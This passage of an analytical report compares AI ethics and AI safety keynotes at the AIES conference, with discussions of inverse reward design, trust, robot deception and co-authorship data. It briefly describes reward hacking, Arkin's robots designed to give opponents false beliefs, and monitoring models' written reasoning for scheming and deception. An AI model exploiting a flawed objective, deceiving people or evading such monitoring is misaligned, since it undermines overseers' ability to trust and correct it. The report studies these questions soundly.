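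Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with no lava in training and 5% lava in the tests. Their robot drove into lava less often than one that optimized the proxy directly, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method also reduced reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its objective. In that test, two sensors had agreed in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. All the methods did much worse when a classifier sorted every square into a familiar type of terrain, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

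A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires a lot of computation, and it works only if the candidate objectives include one close to the true objective. The experiments used simple simulated worlds and proxy objectives supplied by the researchers, so they don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real designers make.

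Two later papers made the method more practical. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let designers write an objective for each environment and combined them, treating each as separate evidence of what the designer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) had the system ask the designer questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had expected to be the key next step.

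This is AI safety research because it aims to make a system behave as intended even when its designer has made a mistake. It concerns accidents on the scale of one robot and does not address human extinction.

Dragan's later career is more closely connected to long-term risk. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, lists Dragan as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in its profile *Anca Dragan*. In *What to optimize for*, a July 2025 talk at a machine learning conference, Dragan called choosing what to optimize a deeper and harder question than how to optimize it, and described applying the lessons of this earlier work to Google's Gemini models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe their team as Google DeepMind's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk, and say it now focuses more on putting its methods into production.

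The original formula is hard to apply to a large language model, since nobody can list and compare all the objectives its developer might have written. Developers instead rely heavily on people's comparisons between answers, another of the channels in Dragan's 2019 abstract. The basic problem remains, because a reward that works well in training can still fail in a new situation.

Researchers therefore also want ways to notice when a model has the wrong goal. In an essay published by the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Dragan argue for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. Inverse reward design makes a robot account for possible errors in its objective, but monitoring is useful even for models that don't do this.

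### Trust, deception and norms

David Danks, a philosopher who spoke at the same conference as Dragan and again in 2024, thought that people who called for trustworthy AI rarely explained what they meant. In the abstract of his 2019 talk, he argues that there are several kinds of trustworthiness, and that the right kind depends on a person's goals and how they interact with the system. A factory worker beside a robot arm, for example, mainly needs to predict its movements. Someone who asks an AI system to manage their savings can't check every decision, and needs it to serve their interests in unforeseen situations.

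Danks said trustworthiness is arguably the main thing we should want from an AI system. The second example is close to Dragan's problem. But the talk only touches on safety research, because it clarifies what engineers should aim for without offering a way to achieve it.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, spoke in Oxford in 2022 about robots that deceive. The talk had the same title as his 2012 report, *Robots that Need to Mislead*. The report describes three projects for the US Navy and defines deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator.

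In the first project, robots played hide-and-seek. A robot checked whether it was in conflict with its opponent, worked out what the opponent could see and do, and acted to give the opponent a false belief. The second project imitated squirrels, which visit empty food stores when a thief is nearby. In simulation, this trick delayed discovery of the real store.

The third project was about weak birds that pretend to be strong when a flock harasses a predator. Bluffing worked best when the extra birds brought the flock up to the size needed to drive the predator away. In smaller flocks, honesty led to the fewest deaths, since a weak bird was likely to die if the predator attacked it.

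Arkin's robots mislead an opponent by design, whereas many safety researchers worry about AI systems that mislead the people in charge of them. The talk therefore touches on safety mainly through its warnings. According to the 2012 report, the techniques could raise serious ethical concerns if they spread beyond the military. In Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin added a fourth kind of deception, for the benefit of the person deceived, and warned that people might become unable to trust their own devices. According to Paulus, the Oxford talk called for open discussion of technologies that are undesirable but sometimes necessary.

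Bertram Malle of Brown University, who also spoke in Oxford, wanted to base trust in machines on norms. Paulus reports that Malle saw a need to turn broad values like fairness into concrete norms for a particular community, which could then justify what a machine does. For example, "respect privacy" is too vague for a hospital robot. A concrete norm would let it discuss a patient's medicine with a nurse but not with a visitor.

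Malle's approach comes closer to safety research than Danks's talk does, because engineers can build in and test a specific norm. But a community can have bad norms, just as most Moral Machine players can have unfair preferences, and a system that faithfully follows bad norms will do harm. The approach therefore needs a way to criticize norms as well as find them.

Malle has since extended these questions to language models. In slides for the 2025 ORIGen Workshop, he asks which moral attributes these models should have and how to design them so that they really have those attributes. He also reports that about 70% of people consider robots and AI suitable targets of blame. Companies might welcome this, because customers who blame the machine may not blame its maker.

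### Kohno on computer security

According to the subtitle Smith gives, Tadayoshi Kohno's 2026 talk in Malmö was to offer "Lessons and Provocations for AI and AI Ethics" from 25 years of computer security research. Kohno was among the researchers who showed in 2010 that an attacker connected to a car's internal network could disable its brakes. This was possible without anyone involved having bad values or writing a bad objective.

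Security researchers assume that someone is actively looking for a system's weaknesses, so even rare failures can matter. Alice might accept a robot that fails on one map in a million, because she is unlikely to encounter that map. But an attacker who can find it will build it on purpose. A good average test score is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack.

AI also makes it harder to define an attack. A person who puts a sticker on a stop sign may cause a car to misread it without breaking into the car's computer. Society + Technology at UW's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* records a May 2024 public discussion of such problems that included Kohno and Ryan Calo, the law professor who gave an AIES keynote in 2019. If tricking a robot counts as hacking, the law may make it easier to punish attackers, but it could also threaten researchers who trick robots to find their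 faults.

AI safety as defined here includes preventing misuse, and therefore protecting AI systems from attackers. But Kohno's title refers to AI in general and AI ethics in particular, so the talk probably touched on safety without being mainly about it.

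## How do the keynotes reflect the divide between AI ethics and AI safety?

AIES has invited far more speakers on AI ethics than on AI safety. Of the 32 keynotes with a known subject, 18 deal with discrimination, inequality, law or accountability, one is clearly about safety, and none is about long-term risk. This does not show that the organisers took a side, because the papers that researchers submit to AIES lean much the same way, and a rare subject could be missing from so few keynotes by chance.

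### What each side says the other neglects

AI ethics researchers complain that safety researchers draw attention, money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the "distraction argument". Engineers complain that critiques like Gebru's give them little to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". Safety researchers can add that ethics leaves out the largest risks, a criticism Roytburg and Miller make of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. They also criticize major international reports on AI safety for largely neglecting bias and fairness.

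The distraction argument depends on two premises, that catastrophe is improbable and that both kinds of research compete for the same limited money and attention. Many safety researchers reject the first premise. The second is doubtful for some funding, since a donor who wants to prevent human extinction might not otherwise have paid for research on hiring software. It is more plausible for a minister's time or space on a newspaper's front page.

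*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways the two groups deal with each other. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, or share a venue while talking past one another ("compartmentalized coexistence"). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the fourth, "critical bridging", in which the groups state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together. Access for auditors is probably such a problem, because people who test a company's model for bias and people who test it for dangerous abilities both need the company to give them access.

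Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also use a broad idea of AI safety. The most common risks in the safety papers they collected include poor modelling choices, overfitting and bad benchmarks, all of which can hurt people now. They ask whether researchers could treat today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control as points on one continuum, along which people lose power and agency. They leave the question open, and funders who adopted this view would still have to decide which end of the continuum to fund first.

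### How rarely the two groups write together

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including AIES. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and only 9.5% of these matched keywords for both topics. They also found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people from the same group, safety or ethics.

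That figure probably overstates the separation. Authors get their labels from the same papers that link them to each other, so people who write together tend to share a label. And among authors with at least two papers, 51% matched keywords from both lists.

The paper's claim that a few people hold the two fields together is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the split between ethics and safety. Their evidence on distance is better and shows a real but moderate gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% with random labels.

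Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, using their titles and abstracts. Some subjects belonged almost entirely to one side. For example, ethics researchers studied management by algorithm and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions, while safety researchers studied systems that improve themselves. Both sides worked on explaining models, flawed benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two sets of papers have become more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making papers sound alike.

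Their ethics papers are all the papers from AIES and the ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. A safety paper presented at AIES therefore counts as an ethics paper, which makes the overlap look somewhat larger than it is.

### The keynotes by theme

The table below counts a talk under every theme that is a main subject of its title or abstract. The middle column is based on abstracts. The right-hand column covers 11 talks, including all six from Oxford, and is based on titles alone. Under a stricter count, their themes would be unknown. Birhane's cancelled talk is included because the organisers chose it.

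| Theme | Sorted by abstract | Sorted by title alone |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and inequality (10) | Rose, Athey, McIlwain, Gurumurthy, Ajunwa, Gebru, Narayanan, Fernandez | Birhane, Ricaurte |
| Law, accountability and who decides (10) | Rose, Calo, Pasquale, Neff, Gurumurthy, Dabrock, Wachter | Raji, Zimmermann, Larsson |
| Values, trust and human character (7) | Rahwan and Awad, Lin, Priyadarshi, Danks | Arkin, Vallor, Malle |
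| The field of AI ethics itself (6) | Calo, Neff, Gebru, Ruttkamp-Bloem | Shklovski, Kohno |
| Work, firms and the economy (4) | Freeman, Athey, Gurumurthy | Levy |
| Data about people (4) | Dabrock, Narayanan, Gurumurthy, Morgenstern | |
| AI safety (1) | Dragan | |
| Long-term risk (0) | | |
| Unknown (3) | Yang, Danks (2024), boyd | |

Someone else would sort a few of these talks differently. Pasquale's, for instance, could also go under discrimination. The third row includes talks by Tenzin Priyadarshi and Shannon Vallor. Priyadarshi asked in 2018 what role humans ought to have as AI feeds a desire for growth and domination. Vallor, according to the report by AI and Faith, compared AI to a mirror that shows patterns in what people do but not their intentions or hopes for the future.

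The count in the safety row depends most on definitions. Six other talks touched on safety, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's broad view of safety would add two more. Morgenstern spoke about distribution shift, which they identify as a problem in both fields, and Fernandez spoke about stalking and deepfake pornography, which are misuses of technology. Nine of the 32 talks would then have some connection to safety. The count for long-term risk would remain zero under any reasonable definition.

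### Contributed papers and sponsors

Researchers brought long-term risk to AIES in their own papers. The 2022 *Program Guide* lists "A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI", by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, and "Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor", by Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen. None of the six invited talks in Oxford had a similar title. Both papers were in a one-hour session of 15 short talks, about four minutes each. The same session included Raji's paper on outside auditors and Kasirzadeh's on fairness and structural injustice, so work from both sides of the divide was presented together.

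The contrast with the invited talks is only weak evidence that the keynotes neglect long-term risk. AIES accepted 79 papers that year, and two of them had long-term or existential risk in the title. If each keynote had a 2-in-79 chance of covering that subject, the probability that none of six would cover it is (77/79)⁶, or about 86%. For all 32 keynotes, it is (77/79)³², or about 44%. Organisers don't choose speakers at random, and the share of such papers varied from year to year, but on these numbers the keynotes neglect long-term risk no more than the papers do.

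The conference has included papers on AI safety, in the wider sense, since it began in 2018. That year Ryan Carey presented a paper on incorrigibility, meaning a system's resistance to correction by people, and Matthijs Maas presented one on AI accidents. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had two papers on AI alignment. By 2025 the topics had changed with the technology. AIES's *Program Guide* (2025) lists papers on goal drift in language model agents, on how to analyse incidents that agents cause, and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers. The two keynotes that year were on gender-based violence and the future of AI ethics.

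The conference's sponsors also changed. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six, including the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, two non-profits concerned with risks to humanity's survival. AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists ten, including both non-profits, Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. AIES (2026) lists only Google and IBM for the Malmö conference.

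This doesn't show whether the sponsors influenced the choice of keynotes. Both existential-risk organisations sponsored the 2018 conference, which had no safety keynote, and the 2019 conference, which had one. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* (2026) lists low fees and student scholarships as the uses of sponsors' money, though in 2022 the organisers also thanked sponsors for helping to support invited speakers. Contact also continued after the sponsorship ended, as Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a Future of Life Institute researcher, attended the 2023 meeting in Montréal.

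### Talks about the divide itself

A few speakers addressed questions underlying the divide. Ryan Calo argued in 2019 that the words people use for AI favour some policies over others. Calling AI a "race" that America must win makes cooperation look foolish, whereas calling it a global project invites every country to contribute. The phrase "killer robot" is meant to bring about limits on autonomous weapons. In the abstract on AIES's website, Calo says that the terms "ethics" and "governance" also favour a smaller role for government, though less overtly.

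Calo's argument also applies to the word "safety". People know the word from aircraft, medicines and food, which governments inspect and can take off the market, so "AI safety" might invite more regulation than "AI ethics" does. It could also discourage regulation if people come to see safety as a technical matter that companies handle in their own laboratories. The word's meaning is also in dispute. One of the Madrid papers, by Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli, is titled "Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence".

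Annette Zimmermann's 2023 keynote was about who decides how fast companies release generative AI. Emily Dardaman, who attended the first day in Montréal, reports in *Deciding who decides* (2023) that Zimmermann asked who can deploy powerful models unilaterally. Zimmermann wanted to combine regulation of deployment, self-regulation by industry and new forums for democratic deliberation. The key point was that deliberation is limited by which questions are on the agenda. For example, a city might ask a citizens' panel how its hospitals should use a chatbot. However well the panel deliberates, it cannot answer "not yet" if someone else has already decided that the hospitals will use one.

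People who fear discrimination and people who fear loss of control may both want a company to slow down, for different reasons. Zimmermann's point also applies to safety researchers, because a small group of experts deciding which risks justify a delay would also be setting an agenda. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers almost never use participatory methods, in which researchers involve the people affected.

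That year's panel, "Large Language Models: Hype, Hope, and Harm", included Kasirzadeh, the computer scientist Kate Larson, the lawyer Gary Marchant and Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who studies AI in medicine. In Dardaman's account, Larson reminded researchers of AI's past booms and busts and warned against overstated claims. The other three agreed that ethics, safety and governance researchers should hold a deliberate, democratic conversation about AI development. Dardaman opens with a joke about conference talks that end by calling for "diverse stakeholders" without saying who or how, and the same criticism seems to apply to the panel's conclusion.

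Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, addressed the divide most directly. Ruttkamp-Bloem's Madrid keynote divided the recent history of AI ethics into phases. Until about 2020, people understood AI ethics as a set of principles and produced "reams of documents" that said little about how to act on those principles. Around 2021 they realised that most of these documents had achieved almost nothing. A "technical turn" followed, from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how". According to the abstract published by AIES, this turn culminated in a change in how people talk about responsible AI, "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk". Ruttkamp-Bloem worries about the change because of the "so-called 'AI power paradox'", a phrase the abstract doesn't explain, and fears that AI ethics may disappear from the debate.

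As a remedy, Ruttkamp-Bloem proposed asking about the "why". AI ethics would become a "dynamic reasoning system" that helps societies build resilience against potential harm and work out the conditions under which they can thrive with AI. Regulating the technology would no longer be the main aim. This position differs somewhat from that of Wachter, who defended regulation against repeal a year later.

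The shift from talking about harm to talking about risk matters because harm has a victim. A woman who loses her benefits through a computer error can say what happened to her and demand a remedy. If officials talk instead about a 1% risk of error, her loss becomes part of a statistic that they weigh against savings, and those who manage the statistic gain influence over the people counted in it.

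A safety researcher could reply that some harms leave nobody to complain, and that human extinction can only be discussed beforehand, as a risk. Ruttkamp-Bloem's own proposal is about "potential harm", which is close to risk. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophical work on superintelligence and to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from 2016, so it did not grow out of a technical turn in ethics around 2021. Ruttkamp-Bloem also led the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation, which Roytburg and Miller criticize for ignoring catastrophic risk. A safety researcher could therefore argue that attention moved to safety partly because ethics had left a gap.

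AIES's own programmes also fit the history imperfectly. The first conference, in 2018, already had a session of technical papers on bias and fairness, and in 2019 Whittlestone and colleagues gave a paper on the "role and limits" of principles. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that safety papers have been moving towards ethics papers, the opposite direction to the one in Ruttkamp-Bloem's story. But Ruttkamp-Bloem was talking more about public and political narratives than research papers, and may well be right about those. Even if safety research filled a real gap, officials could still use the language of risk to avoid answering for harm they have already done.

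### Other explanations for the pattern

The programme chairs' disciplines may partly explain the shortage of safety keynotes, since none of them guarantees a place for a safety researcher, but they are not a sufficient explanation. Huw Price, the philosophy chair in 2018, was academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, yet the philosophy slot went to Patrick Lin's talk on driverless cars. After 2019, AIES continued to invite computer scientists, including Gebru, Narayanan, Raji and Morgenstern, but none of them gave a talk that was clearly about safety.

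Perhaps safety researchers go elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, but safety researchers publish at the big machine learning conferences, on their laboratories' websites and in online forums. They may also feel that AIES isn't meant for them. The 2026 call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), opens by describing AI as infrastructure that shapes governance, labour, knowledge and social relations, which might lead someone who studies deceptive models to submit to a machine learning conference instead. A newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, aims to serve both ethics and safety researchers, though Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put them in separate tracks.

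This explains the papers better than the keynotes. Authors choose where to submit, but organisers can invite people who would never have sent them a paper. The organisers invited a theologian and a civil liberties campaigner.

Organisers also choose speakers months ahead, so a lineup is weak evidence of what they think about recent events. The Malmö conference took place within two weeks of the end of OpenAI's autumn 2026 pause in training its most capable models, but AIES had announced the speakers before the pause ended.

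The organisers may also have invited safety researchers who declined, but AIES doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't check. Stuart Russell, a prominent safety researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, was on the programme committee in 2018 and 2019. A general boycott by safety researchers is therefore unlikely for those two years, though individuals may still have declined keynotes then or later.
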